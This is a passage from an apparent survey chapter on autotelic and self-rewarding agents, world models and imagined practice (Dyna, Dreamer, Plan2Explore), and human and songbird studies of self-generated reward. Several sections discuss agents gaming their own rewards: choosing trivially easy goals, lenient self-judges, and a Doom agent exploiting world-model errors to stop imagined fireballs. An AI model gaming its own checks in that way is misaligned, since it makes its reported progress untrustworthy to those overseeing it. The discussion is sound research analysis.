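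A real robot arm learned to reach a position after about an hour of practice. Learning to push a puck took about two and a half times as many steps. The researchers then set goals for the arm and measured by hand where the puck ended up. Over 15 trials, it stopped an average of 4.5 cm from the goal, compared with 14.9 cm for an arm that used hindsight relabelling and compared pixels. The hand measurement matters because the arm's own reward could have been misleading, for example if the encoder had ignored the puck and the arm had scored well with the puck in the wrong place.

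The follow-up *Contextual Imagined Goals for Self-Supervised Robotic Learning* (2019) points out that the method assumes the agent can reach every state in its data at any time. If someone replaces a red puck with a blue one, the arm may keep setting itself goals that show a red puck.

### Sentences as goals

A random code resembles pictures the agent has already seen, but a sentence can combine familiar words to describe something it has never seen. *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) introduces an agent called IMAGINE that is built on this idea. IMAGINE can move around a simple two-dimensional world, grasp objects, and make animals grow by bringing them food or water. It can also make plants grow, but only with water.

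A program called the social partner plays the part of a parent. When the agent announces a goal, the partner puts the objects it needs into the scene. After the attempt, the partner describes what the agent did in phrases like "grasp red cat", which the agent adds to its possible goals. The agent also uses these descriptions to train its reward function, a network that takes a scene and a sentence and outputs 1 if the sentence is true of what happened and 0 otherwise. It treats each description as an example of success, and each known goal the partner didn't mention as an example of failure.

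The agent invents goals by swapping words. It treats "grasp" and "grow" as interchangeable because it has heard both "grasp red lion" and "grow red lion", so it turns "grasp green tree" into "grow green tree". Some invented goals are nonsense, such as "go left right", and some are impossible, such as "grow red lamp". Only about 45% were achievable.

The partner never described 64 of the 256 achievable goals, including all those about growing plants. After training, the researchers tested the agent on these 64:

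| Agent | Success on goals never described |
|---|---|
| With goal imagination | 76% |
| Without goal imagination | 51% |
| With imagination, but a policy network that takes in the whole scene at once | 15% |
| The same network without imagination | 17% |

The first two agents' policy networks handled each object separately, which made it easier to apply what they had learned about one object to another. Inventing goals helped only with that design. Goals made of random words didn't help, so the gain didn't come simply from having more goals. The agent still benefited when it invented half as many of the test goals, and it did about as well on those it hadn't invented as on similar ones it had.

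Before the agent started inventing goals, it brought plants food as often as water, as it had learned to do with animals. It had already learned a reward function for "grow" from animals, and this function gave a reward only when the plant grew. The agent gradually switched to water, so it learned a correct new behaviour from its own reward, without anyone telling it whether it had grown a plant. The partner did help by making sure the scene contained water whenever the agent tried to grow a plant.

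Colas and colleagues say that their agent never receives external rewards. Its numerical rewards don't come from outside, but its partner's descriptions are close to external feedback. When the partner lists everything the agent achieved, the agent can infer that it failed if its goal is missing from the list. The agent had to judge the result without this help only when it had invented the goal.

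The agent could manage with much less help from its partner than it usually got. When the partner was present for a random 10% of attempts, agents with imagination did as well on the test goals as agents without imagination whose partner was always present. Agents with imagination did even better when the partner was present only for the first 10% of training.

### SIMA 2 and its judge

Later systems replace the social partner with a large pretrained model. Google DeepMind's SIMA 2, announced in November 2025, plays three-dimensional video games from the screen image, using keyboard and mouse controls. Google DeepMind built it from Gemini, its general-purpose AI model, and trained it mainly on recordings of people playing (SIMA Team, 2025, *SIMA 2*).

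To let the agent improve without further human demonstrations, the team added two more copies of Gemini, a task setter and a judge. The task setter looks at the game and suggests something the agent could probably do. The judge watches a video of the attempt and scores it from 0 to 100, based on whether the agent completed the task and whether it took unnecessary actions. A score of 50 or more counts as success. The team adjusted the judge's instructions until its scores agreed with people's preferences on a small set of videos. The agent then trains on its own scored attempts.

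The first test was in ASKA, a Viking survival game that the agent hadn't trained on. Given a fixed list of tasks, such as putting out a campfire, it at first succeeded at less than a quarter of them. It eventually succeeded at all of them, and its average score passed that of experienced human players. But these scores came from the same judge that had trained it, so some of the gain could reflect the judge's mistakes. Elsewhere in the paper, the team used programmed tests for ASKA that read text off the screen, but it reported this result in the judge's scores.

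A second experiment offers better evidence. This time the task setter chose the tasks and was instructed to focus on skills that would help the agent progress in the game. Afterwards, a person told the agent what to do next at each stage. It got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour. The shelter is evidence of the agent's skill that doesn't rely on the judge's opinion, though this was a demonstration and not a large trial.

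The team also trained the agent in city scenes produced by Genie 3, a model that generates a world as the agent moves through it. The agent's scores, again given by the judge, rose on most tasks in natural landscapes it had never trained in.

### When a fixed test disagrees

*GameBoyWorlds* (Ashok, Shen and colleagues, September 2026) is a set of games for testing whether agents can improve without human guidance. It has 500 hand-made tasks, such as unlocking a door or catching a fish, across ten Game Boy games. For each task, a program checks the screen to see whether the agent has completed it. The agent may practise only on the first game in each series, and during practice it gets no score from the game.

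One of the methods they tried closely follows the autotelic loop. Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, looks at the screen, proposes a task, attempts it and judges whether it succeeded. If so, it practises the task again from slightly different starting points. A second model then learns to imitate the attempts that Gemma judged successful. The resulting agent did worse on the 500 tasks than the agent did before this practice.

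A plausible reason is that the judge made too many mistakes. Before any practice, the models often misread the screen while playing, and they may also misread it while judging. Suppose an agent succeeds at 10 of 100 attempts, and the judge is right 90% of the time. The judge accepts nine of the successes but also nine of the 90 failures, so half of the examples the agent learns from are failures. If the agent had succeeded at 50 attempts, the judge would have accepted 45 successes and five failures, and only a tenth of the examples would be failures. The same judge therefore produces a much worse set of training examples when the tasks are hard.

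*Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) warns that treating an automated judge's verdicts as always correct can bias learning. It proposes estimating the judge's error rates and using them to correct the reward.

Ashok and colleagues also used curiosity to produce a guide to each game. An agent explored the game, earning rewards for finding unfamiliar screens, and Gemma turned the moments that earned the most reward into written advice. The guides improved performance by 22% on some games but reduced it by 30% in the worst case.

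The Game Boy result shows that an agent can approve its own attempts and still get worse, and that only a separate test will reveal the decline. It doesn't show that SIMA 2's gains were illusory, since SIMA 2 started with a great deal of human gameplay and people had helped calibrate its judge.

### What still came from outside

None of these agents started from nothing, but they depended on people for different things:

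| System | Source of possible goals | What the judge was based on | Other outside help | Final check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nair and colleagues | Pictures from the robot's own camera | The same pictures, without labels | Choice of robot, objects and permitted movements | People measuring distances |
| Colas and colleagues | The partner's descriptions and new combinations of their words | The partner's descriptions | A ready-made breakdown of each scene into objects; scenes arranged to suit the goal | Programmed tests on goals never described |
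| SIMA Team | Gemini's suggestions, guided by written instructions; people for the fixed list | Gemini's pretraining and people's preferences | Human gameplay; practice in other games on tasks with programmed tests | Mostly the same judge; in one case, progress through the game |
| Ashok and colleagues | Gemma's suggestions | Gemma's pretraining | Written instructions for playing and judging | Programmed tests on 500 hand-made tasks |

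Nair's robot is the clearest example of an agent learning without external feedback, because nobody told it, directly or through descriptions, whether it had succeeded while it was practising. It also had the narrowest range of goals, all arrangements of a few objects on a table.

The newer agents can set themselves almost any task they can put into words, but they rely on what people have written and recorded. Even that isn't enough to play games well. Without training on gameplay, the version of Gemini used in SIMA 2 succeeded at only 3.2% of the team's tasks, and a larger version at 7.0%.

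SIMA 2 rewards itself only if "the agent" means the whole system, including the judge, rather than just the model that plays. Either way, much of the judge's standard comes from people.

### Setting an easy test

An agent that sets both its own goal and the test for reaching it could make both easy. It could choose the goal of standing still, or count any result as success. Either way, it would collect plenty of reward without learning anything.

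Nair's formula shows how this might happen. If the encoder gave every picture the same code, z and z_g would always be equal, and the arm would get the highest possible reward whatever it did. But the encoder is trained to produce codes from which the decoder can rebuild the pictures, not to increase the reward, so pictures that look very different need different codes. Likewise, IMAGINE's reward function learns to match the partner's descriptions, whether or not that helps the agent succeed. The danger is greatest when the part that sets the goals or judges the results is rewarded for the agent's success.

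One way to keep an agent from setting itself easy goals is to have it choose goals by learning progress, meaning how much its success rate is rising. Suppose an agent can always stand still, can never lift the table, and has raised its success rate at pushing a puck to the edge from 20% to 35%. It has made no progress on the first two goals, so it practises the third. The SIMA Team suggests that its task setter could choose tasks this way.

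Other systems look for tasks of medium difficulty. In *Playful Agentic Robot Learning* (2026), a language model invents play tasks for a robot and favours unfamiliar ones that it predicts the robot will complete about half the time. The robot saves successful skills in a library for later use. In *DAEDALUS* (2026), one AI agent invents tasks for another to solve in a set of simulated apps, and makes a task harder if the other agent solves it easily. The system saves what it learns as written notes, and the researchers test these notes on separate tasks.

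These methods can prevent goals from being too easy, but they don't guarantee a reliable test of whether the agent has reached them. If the judge gradually becomes more lenient, the success rate can rise from 20% to 35%, just as it would if the agent were improving. The agent would then spend more time on the goals where its judge was getting worse.

Keeping the test fixed prevents this drift, but a fixed test can still be wrong. *Reward Engine* (2026), which deals with office tasks such as reconciling spreadsheets, gives the example of a check that reads the wrong column. The agent must therefore test each check it writes on examples with known answers before relying on it, and any later repair must leave the check's previous correct verdicts unchanged. The agent uses these checks to criticise its attempts and choose between them, but the researchers haven't yet tested them as a reward for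 training.

People can also write a fixed test. An agent that trains on the results is receiving external feedback. If people use the test only after training, as Ashok and colleagues did, the agent still learns from its own reward, and the test shows whether the learning worked. According to *Is this machine playing?* (2026), some recent systems that invent their own training problems filter them with programs that can check the answers. This makes the reward more reliable but limits the agent to problems these programs can check.

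A test written in advance also covers only goals that someone has thought of. Colas and colleagues had deliberately withheld the goals of growing plants, so they could test whether their agent had learned to grow them. The agent also tried to grow furniture by bringing it food and water. These attempts failed, but the researchers counted them as useful exploration and compared them to a child's attempts to feed a doll.

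## Can a machine learn from outcomes it only imagines?

The agent that tried to grow furniture had to bring food to the furniture to learn that nothing would happen. An agent with a world model could first try the idea in imagination, but it would learn only what its model predicts. A model trained only on examples of animals growing when fed might predict that a chair would grow too.

Some agents use a world model to look ahead before they act. John (2026), in *A New Kind of AI Model Gives Robots a Visual Imagination*, describes a robot that generates a video of what might happen next before it moves. Looking ahead helps the robot choose an action but needn't change its policy, so it may have to imagine the same thing again when it next faces the same choice. Other agents practise in imagination, which *World Models* (2026), a survey, calls "background planning". They apply their learning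 algorithm to imagined steps as if these had really happened. This changes their policy, so they later behave differently without having to imagine anything.

### One imagined step

Richard Sutton proposed an early system of this kind, Dyna, in 1990. Sutton, in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, describes a loop that the agent runs sometimes in the world and sometimes in its model:

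1. Decide whether the next step will be real or imagined.
2. If it is real, start from the current state. If it is imagined, pick a state to start from.
3. Choose an action using the policy, and get the next state and the reward from the world or from the model.
4. If the step was real, update the model.
5. Calculate the reward prediction error δ, and use it to correct the value function and the policy.

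The last step is the same whether or not anything happened. Suppose A leads to B, B leads to C, and entering C pays 1. Let γ be 0.9, let all values start at zero, and let the agent correct each estimate by the full error. As on the first run down the corridor, one real pass changes only the last value: V(B) becomes 1 while V(A) stays at 0. The agent's model now contains both steps. If the agent imagines going from A to B again, the error is:

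δ = 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9

V(A) rises to its correct value of 0.9 without any new experience. An agent without a model would have had to walk from A to B again. The imagined step gave no reward, so the whole 0.9 comes from the reward of 1 that the agent actually received at C.

Sutton tested Dyna in a six-by-nine grid maze, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. For every real step, the agent took 0, 10 or 100 imagined ones. With 100 imagined steps, it usually followed the shortest route by its fourth trip. Halfway through the second trip, an agent with no imagined steps had learned only the last move before the goal, because each trip added one move to what it knew. By the same point, the agent with 100 imagined steps had worked out what to do across much of the maze.

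In another test, Sutton opened a shortcut after 3,000 steps, when three versions of Dyna had all learned the long way round. Two of them never found it. The shortcut wasn't in their models, so imagining more trips couldn't reveal it. The third version got an extra reward, which it also counted in imagined steps:

bonus = ε√n

Here n is the number of steps since the agent last tried that action in that place in the real environment, and ε (epsilon) is a small constant. With ε = 0.01, an action the agent hasn't tried for 2,500 steps earns a bonus of 0.5. The bonus kept growing until the agent went back to check and found the shortcut. Before the shortcut opened, this agent collected slightly less reward than it could have, because it spent some time checking.

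### Practice inside a learned world

A table can hold every step in a small maze, but not every image a camera might produce. Dreamer, a series of agents that Danijar Hafner and colleagues began publishing in 2020, uses neural networks instead. Its world model compresses each image into a list of numbers and predicts how the list will change after each action. *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two further outputs, which predict the reward and whether the episode will continue. The model learns from stored real experience. The policy and value function then learn from imagined rollouts, which are sequences of states and rewards the model generates.

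A rollout has to stop somewhere, so the agent combines predicted rewards with its value function's estimate of what would come later. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the formula for the return it learns from:

Rₜ = r̂ₜ + γ[(1 − λ)V(sₜ₊₁) + λRₜ₊₁]

The predicted reward is r̂, and λ (lambda) sets how much weight the rest of the rollout gets compared with the value function. At the end of the rollout, the agent uses the value function alone. Suppose a rollout has two steps with predicted rewards of 0 and 1, and the value function assigns 0.5 and 2 to the states they lead to. With γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.5, the return from the second step is 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. The return from the first is 0 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 2.8) ≈ 1.49.

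All four of these inputs come from the agent's own networks, so the reward arises inside the agent. But the reward predictor learned from rewards the agent had actually received. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that Dreamer 3 learned to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft without any human data. The agent played the game, which rewarded its progress, and its model learned from the results.

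### Diamonds without playing

In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) gave Dreamer 4 the same goal of finding a diamond, but it practised only in imagination, without playing the game during training. The agent starts with nothing in a randomly generated world and has to gather wood, stone and iron and make a series of tools before it can mine a diamond. Experienced players take about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

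The agent learned from 2,541 hours of recordings of people playing Minecraft. Training had three stages:

1. The world model learned to predict the next frame of video from the earlier frames and the player's actions.
2. The policy learned to copy the players. A reward predictor learned to recognise success at 20 tasks, such as mining a log or making a furnace, from labels in the recordings that marked when these things happened.
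3. The policy practised in imagination. Each rollout started from a moment in a recording, the world model generated what followed, and the reward predictor scored it.

The researchers then tested the agent in 1,000 hour-long games:

| Milestone | After copying players | After practice in imagination |
|---|---|---|
| Stone pickaxe | 89.4% | 90.1% |
| Furnace | 51.1% | 58.1% |
| Iron ingot | 27.8% | 39.5% |
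| Iron pickaxe | 16.9% | 29.0% |
| Diamond | 0.0% | 0.7% |

Both columns come from the same recordings and the same world model, so the difference between them shows what practice in imagination added. The practice made little difference to the early milestones, which the agent already reached in most games, and more to the later ones. It also cut the average time to an iron pickaxe from 17.0 to 13.3 minutes. The agent still got diamonds in only seven of 1,000 games.

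Hafner and colleagues write on their project page that the reward predictor accurately recognises success even in imagined scenes. The agent's results in the real game support this indirectly, because training on badly mistaken rewards would probably have made it play worse.

Although the game never scored the agent's own play during training, the definition of success came from labels on people's play rather than from the agent. During the tests, the agent also followed a written list of 25 instructions, from "mine ten logs" to "mine diamonds". Hafner and colleagues suggest that a future version could find such intermediate goals for itself.

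Other researchers have built on both systems. A team backed by Reactor released an open reproduction of Dreamer 4 in July 2026, according to Noqta's *OpenDreamer* (2026). *DiffDreamer* (2026) applies the Dreamer 3 approach to flying quadcopters. In *Probabilistic Dreaming for World Models*, Wong (2026) let a Dreamer agent follow several imagined futures at once instead of one, which raised its score in a simple chasing game by 4.5%.

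### What imagination can't add

Suppose the agent at B could also go to D, where it has never been, and its reward predictor predicts a reward of 2 for entering D. Imagining the step from B to D raises V(B) from 1 to 2, and imagining the step from A to B then raises V(A) to 1.8. Further imagined steps won't change these values, because they are already consistent with the model. If entering D actually gives no reward, the agent can learn this only by going there or getting other evidence about D. Once it has corrected the prediction, a few more imagined steps will return V(B) to 1 and V(A) to 0.9.

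An agent can therefore use imagination to spread reward information it already has and to combine pieces of it into plans it has never carried out, but imagining a place it has never been doesn't test whether its reward predictor is right about that place.

Information theory has a general version of this argument, called the data processing inequality:

I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

W is some fact about the world, X is the agent's data, and Y is anything the agent computes from that data. I is mutual information, the same measure as in the formula for empowerment. Suppose D is equally likely to give a reward of 2 or 0, and the agent's experience provides no evidence about which. The right-hand side is then zero, so an imagined visit to D provides no information about its reward, however detailed the visit is. A real visit provides one bit, which is enough to determine the reward.

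A reward predictor can be right about unfamiliar cases when they resemble familiar ones. The Dreamer 4 predictor presumably recognised diamonds in imagined caves that no player had recorded, and Colas's agent learned what "grow" means from animals and applied it correctly to plants. In such cases the agent's data contain information about the new case, which the agent can use when it imagines that case. But imagining the case again doesn't give the agent more reason to trust the prediction.

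The same limit applies to a learning rule in *Beyond Experience*, which the researchers tested against the behaviour of rodents. When an outcome is better or worse than expected, the rule also corrects the values of options the animal didn't try, in proportion to how strongly its internal model links them to the one it did. If the error is 0.5 and the model gives a correlation of −0.8, the correction to the other option is based on an error of −0.4. The animal learns about something it hasn't experienced, but it needs a real outcome to produce the first error. (Whether people can learn from wholly imagined outcomes is a question for experiments on people.)

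### Games and proofs

Chess seems to be a counterexample. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) contrasts the data processing inequality with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, without outside data. The rules of chess fit in a short program, yet AlphaZero's training produced megabytes of knowledge about openings, tactics and the value of pieces.

AlphaZero could learn so much because an imagined game of chess is as good as a real one. The rules determine what each move leads to and whether the final position is checkmate, so the program's model has no errors and its test of success is correct even in positions nobody has ever reached. Proofs are similar, since a program that knows the rules of a formal system can check whether each step follows from the ones before. In both cases the model includes the test of success, so computation alone can produce new knowledge.

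This doesn't violate the inequality, which ignores the computation needed to extract information. Someone with unlimited computing power could work out the best move in every position from the rules alone, and would learn nothing from AlphaZero's games. AlphaZero has limited computing power, so it had to discover good moves by playing. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) similarly distinguishes computation, which can bring out what a fixed set of data already implies, from observation, intervention or independent verification, which can add new information.

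Even in chess, some facts about a game can't be worked out from the rules. AlphaZero could play against itself forever without learning that a particular opponent panics when short of time.

Most of the world has no complete rulebook for an agent to start from. Mint's *AI tools are being prepared for the physical world* gives the example of a shop where fish are rotting in a broken freezer that the camera doesn't show. A robot shopkeeper that practised in a simulation based on the video might become very good at serving customers but still sell them rotten fish.

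### Playing the model instead of the game

Prediction errors are especially harmful when an agent searches for the policy with the highest predicted reward, because the search tends to select policies that the model overestimates. Suppose 100 policies are all actually worth 10, and the model's estimates are 3 too high for half of them and 3 too low for the rest. The search will always return a policy with an estimated value of 13.

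In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) used a scene from the game Doom in which an agent must dodge fireballs thrown by monsters. The reward was the number of time steps the agent survived, up to 2,100. The researchers recorded 10,000 attempts by an agent moving at random and used them to train a world model to predict what would happen next, including whether the agent would die. A new agent then trained entirely inside the model. In early experiments, it learned to move in a way that stopped the imagined monsters from firing. If a fireball began to form anyway, the agent could put it out by moving in a certain way. These tricks didn't work in the real game.

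Ha and Schmidhuber's remedy was to make the imagined game less predictable. A setting called temperature controls how much randomness the model adds to its predictions. They trained agents at five temperatures and then tested them in the real game:

| Temperature | Average survival in imagination | Average survival in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
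| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

An agent moving at random survived for 210 steps in the real game, so the two agents with nearly perfect imagined scores had learned nothing useful. At the lowest temperature, the imagined monsters never fired whatever the agent did, so it didn't need to exploit the model to survive. Raising the temperature added randomness, which made the model harder to exploit, but at 1.30 the imagined game became too difficult to learn from well.

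The imagined scores were highest for the agents that did worst in the real game, and someone choosing a temperature by imagined score would have picked 0.10. The researchers learned that 1.15 was best only by testing the agents in the real game, so their remedy also depended on outside evidence.

Long rollouts add to the problem, because each imagined step starts from the result of the one before. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) warns that errors can accumulate and bias the agent's decisions. If each step has a 1% chance of going wrong and mistakes never correct themselves, a 15-step rollout has an 86% chance of staying accurate, but a 100-step rollout has a 37% chance.

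A more direct remedy is to let the agent act in the world and train the model on what happens. If a policy relies on a mistake in the model, trying it out exposes the mistake. Dyna and the earlier Dreamer agents do this continually.

Dreamer 4 couldn't test its predictions in the game during training, so its designers took precautions against errors. They penalised the policy for moving too far from the human players' behaviour, which kept it mostly in situations covered by the model's training data. They also trained the reward predictor and the copying policy on extra examples of success, but left these out when training the model to predict what happens next, because too many successes might have made it predict success too often.

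Starting from real situations can also help. The Decoder's *LLMs could serve as world models for training AI agents, study finds* describes an experiment in which language models simulated text-based environments. For a simulated shopping site, a score measuring how well success in the model carried over to the site averaged around 70%, but rose to nearly 100% when the researchers started the simulations from real observations.

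### Imagining what would be worth finding out

A curious agent can instead use the weak points of its model to decide where to explore. Most of the curiosity rewards described earlier don't help with planning, because the agent has to reach a place to find out how surprising it is, and by then the place is no longer new. *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues, 2020) introduced Plan2Explore, an agent that estimates how much it would learn from a place before going there.

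Plan2Explore trains five small networks alongside its main world model to predict the agent's next observation. The reward for each imagined step is the variance of the five networks' predictions, the disagreement bonus described earlier.

The agent practises in imagination to find actions that lead to the most disagreement, then carries them out in the world. It adds what it sees to its data, retrains all its networks and starts again. Because there is no task, the agent needs neither an outside reward nor a predictor of one.

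Imagination is better suited to rewarding disagreement among the agent's networks than to rewards such as food. The agent can calculate how much its five networks disagree about an unexplored room without going there, whereas it can only predict whether the room contains food. The imagined route to the room may still be wrong, but trying to follow it will reveal the error. An agent that seeks only predicted reward can keep exploiting a mistake in its model for as long as it learns only from imagined outcomes. Plan2Explore tends to go where its model is uncertain, and the visit provides the data to correct the model.

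Disagreement doesn't reveal every mistake, though, because the five networks learn from the same data and can all be wrong in the same way. If all five predicted that a chair would grow when fed, the agent would have no reason to check.

Sekar and colleagues tested Plan2Explore on 20 tasks in which simulated bodies had to stand, run or keep their balance, using only camera images. The agent first explored without knowing the tasks. The researchers then gave it a formula for each task's reward. The agent calculated the reward that each moment of its stored experience would have earned, and used the results to train a reward predictor. It then trained a new policy for the task in imagination, with no further experience of the world. It performed nearly as well as a Dreamer agent that had received the task's reward from the start, and did better on one task, making a one-legged body hop.

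In the most informative test, a two-legged simulated "cheetah" had to run forwards, run backwards and somersault in each direction. The reward for running backwards was the cheetah's backward speed divided by 10 metres per second, capped at 1. A Dreamer agent whose experience came from learning to run forwards did well at running forwards, but did no better on the other three tasks than an agent that had explored at random. Plan2Explore did well on all four tasks.

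## Do people and animals reinforce themselves?

Dreamer and Plan2Explore learn from imagined events because their programmers made the learning algorithm treat imagined steps like real ones. We need experiments to find out whether people also learn from imagined events, since nobody programmed them to. Related experiments have studied birds that practise a song for months without any reward, and people who find an otherwise meaningless event satisfying because they have a goal.

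### Imagined meetings

*Learning from imagined experiences via an endogenous prediction error* (Dabas, Bruckner and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people come to prefer someone after only imagining pleasant times together. Each participant listed 90 people they knew and rated the last 30, because people tend to name their favourites early and the researchers wanted acquaintances the participant felt fairly indifferent about. The researchers then chose six of these acquaintances and put two in a high-reward group, two in a low-reward group, and two in a baseline group that took no part in the main task.

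Participants then lay in a brain scanner and made 96 choices. Each time, they saw one name from the high-reward group and one from the low-reward group, and picked the person they expected to imagine something nicer with. They then read a sentence describing a scene with that person and spent eight seconds imagining it. The acquaintance might wish them a happy birthday in a pleasant scene, or return their bicycle broken in an unpleasant one. The scenes were pleasant 80% of the time for high-reward acquaintances and 30% of the time for low-reward ones. After each scene, participants rated how pleasant it had been.

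The researchers analysed 49 people after excluding one who fell asleep in the scanner. Over the session, participants increasingly chose the high-reward acquaintances. Afterwards, their reported liking for these people had risen relative to any change for the baseline group, while their liking for the low-reward acquaintances stayed about the same. Participants who chose the high-reward acquaintances more often tended to show a larger rise in liking for them (a correlation of 0.40).

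Dabas and colleagues compared five models of people's choices to work out how they had learned. One was the Rescorla–Wagner rule, a simpler version of the formula for δ that considers only the current outcome. Each acquaintance starts with a value of 0.5, which moves part of the way towards each new outcome. A pleasant scene counts as 1 and any other scene as 0. If the value moves a fifth of the way each time, one pleasant scene produces an error of 0.5 and raises the value to 0.6. A second produces an error of 0.4 and raises it to 0.68. A broken bicycle then produces an error of −0.68 and lowers it to about 0.54.

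| Model of how people chose | Average score (lower is better) | Participants it fitted best |
|---|---|---|
| Learn from prediction errors | 62.2 | 32 |
| Learn from prediction errors and also repeat earlier choices | 64.5 | 6 |
| Repeat earlier choices | 73.0 | 11 |
| Mostly stay after a pleasant scene and switch after any other | 111.5 | 0 |
| Choose at random | 135.0 | 0 |

The score penalises a model for each adjustable parameter. Without the penalty, the combined model would have come first, so some participants may have been repeating themselves as well as learning. For 11 of the 49, repetition alone was the best explanation.

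The scans fit the prediction-error account. The ventral striatum, deep in the brain, responds to prediction errors when people receive real rewards. While participants were imagining, its activity rose and fell with the errors the model calculated. The average effect was about four-fifths of the standard deviation between people (d = 0.81). When the error was larger, the ventral striatum's activity was also more closely linked to activity in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, which holds information about familiar people.

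The scans don't establish that the striatum was calculating an error, though. The error is the pleasantness of a scene minus the pleasantness expected, so activity in a region that responded only to pleasantness would also rise and fall with the error. In addition, the scanner measures changes in blood oxygen, which are only an indirect sign of dopamine activity.

### Was it the imagining?

The participants supplied the mental pictures and the feelings, but the experimenters wrote the scenes and set the odds, so any surprise began with a sentence on a screen. A participant could have learned that Sally tends to come with nicer sentences without picturing her.

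Dabas and colleagues have two replies. First, they used an existing method for estimating from brain activity how vividly someone is imagining, and found that participants imagined scenes with high-reward acquaintances more vividly. Among those scenes, the more vivid ones produced stronger feelings. Second, activity in the striatum matched a response lasting the whole eight seconds better than it matched a brief reaction to the sentence.

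Both findings suggest that imagining contributed to the learning. But pleasant scenes may be easier to picture, in which case vividness could accompany the learning without causing it. The experiment had no comparison group that read the sentences without imagining anything, which would have been a more direct test.

In an earlier experiment that relied less on written scenes, Roland Benoit, Philipp Paulus and Daniel Schacter reported in 2019 that people who imagined running into someone they loved at an arbitrary place came to like the place more. Dabas and colleagues give the effect size as d = 0.69 and used it to set their sample size. The place acquired its value much as a secondary reward does, except that participants only imagined the place and the loved one together.

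The pleasure in both experiments came from values people already had. A birthday greeting is only pleasant to someone who cares about birthdays, and meeting a loved one is only pleasant because of a real history with that person. The participants learned nothing about what their acquaintances were really like. Imagining that Sally remembers a birthday doesn't make her more likely to remember it, just as Dreamer can't discover what is in an unvisited cave by imagining it repeatedly.

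Imagining unpleasant scenes didn't make participants like the low-reward acquaintances less. Dabas and colleagues point out that many of these scenes were neutral and that participants imagined them less vividly. They also cite their own earlier evidence that repeatedly imagining someone makes that person more likeable whatever happens in the scene, which could have cancelled out the effect of the unpleasant scenes.

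In CU Boulder's *Your brain on imagination*, Benoit suggests that people could ease tension at work by imagining a good time with a difficult colleague. The experiment doesn't show that this would work, because participants gave their final ratings after the scanning session and nobody tested whether the change lasted or affected how they treated the people they had imagined.

### Holidays and a dopamine drug

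Stronger evidence that dopamine matters comes from an experiment that altered it. In *Dopamine Enhances Expectation of Pleasure in Humans*, Sharot, Shiner and colleagues (2009) asked 61 volunteers how happy they would be to take a holiday in each of 80 places, such as Greece or Thailand. The volunteers took a placebo and imagined holidays in half of the places. Next, 29 took L-DOPA, which boosts dopamine, and 32 took a second placebo. Everyone then imagined holidays in the remaining places. They saw only the name of each place, so they had to make up the holiday themselves.

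They rated all the places again the next day, after the drug had left their bodies. Those who had taken L-DOPA now gave higher ratings to the places they had imagined while on it, but not to the others. The second placebo had no such effect. The more someone's ratings rose, the more often they chose an L-DOPA place over another they had originally rated equally.

L-DOPA raised how much the volunteers later expected to enjoy the real holiday, but it hadn't made them feel happier while they were imagining it. Because the researchers assigned the drug at random, it very likely caused the change, but they couldn't tell how. Dopamine may have reinforced the link between "Greece" and the pleasant feeling of imagining it, as a learning signal would, or it may have helped people remember the imagined holiday. The choices were also hypothetical.

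### A bird practising alone

Male zebra finches, small songbirds that sing to attract mates, spend months teaching themselves a song. *Correctness is its own reward* (2025) describes how a young male memorises an adult's song, then practises by himself until he can reproduce it. In Vice's *The neurochemical feedback loop that keeps birds in tune*, neuroscientist Jesse Goldberg explains that a bird that has memorised a song will keep practising for the next three months even if it is alone in a cage. Nobody feeds it for singing well or tells it how it is doing.

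To improve, the bird must therefore judge its own singing. In *Dopamine neurons encode performance error in singing birds*, Gadagkar, Puzerey and colleagues (2016) looked for this judgement by making finches believe they had sung badly. A computer detected one particular syllable as a finch sang and, a little under half the time, played a 50-millisecond sound over it. The sound was either a piece of a different syllable from the bird's own song or a synthetic noise. Meanwhile, the researchers recorded brain cells in a region that sends dopamine to Area X, a part of the brain finches need to learn songs.

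The researchers recorded 125 cells in 26 birds, and 17 of the cells responded to the apparent mistakes. About 60 milliseconds after the sound began, these cells' activity fell by an average of 75%. When the computer left the syllable alone, their activity rose by an average of 77% at the moment the sound would usually have come. Of the 14 cells that they confirmed were connected to Area X, 13 behaved this way.

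To test whether the cells were reacting to the burst of sound just because it was unpleasant, the researchers also played recordings of the clean and distorted songs to birds that weren't singing. The same cells responded similarly to both. As with the child's throw at the bucket, the sound counted as a miss only because the bird was aiming for a particular song.

In ten birds, Gadagkar and colleagues distorted one syllable about half the time and another about a fifth of the time. If a clean syllable is worth 1 and a distorted one 0, the bird should expect about 0.5 from the first syllable and 0.8 from the second. A clean version should then exceed expectations by 0.5 for the first syllable and 0.2 for the second, and the cells' activity rose roughly in line with this, by 67% and 22%. A distorted version should fall short by 0.5 and 0.8, but activity dropped by about the same amount for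 both, 59% and 63%. Gadagkar and colleagues note that dopamine cells in reward experiments also reflect the size of a disappointment only weakly.

So the bird compares the sound with what it meant to sing, then compares the result with how well it has been singing that syllable lately.

### Learning the song in the first place

Those birds were adults that already knew their song. In 2025, Jonathan Kasdin, Vikram Gadagkar and colleagues published a study in *Nature* of young finches that were still learning theirs. *Songbirds Highlight Dopamine's Role in Learning*, from Columbia's Zuckerman Institute, describes how they recorded six birds for 40 days while measuring dopamine in Area X. Each bird produced thousands of syllables a day. With the help of an AI system, the researchers spent six to seven months identifying the syllables and judging whether each was closer to the bird's eventual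 adult version than the ones before it.

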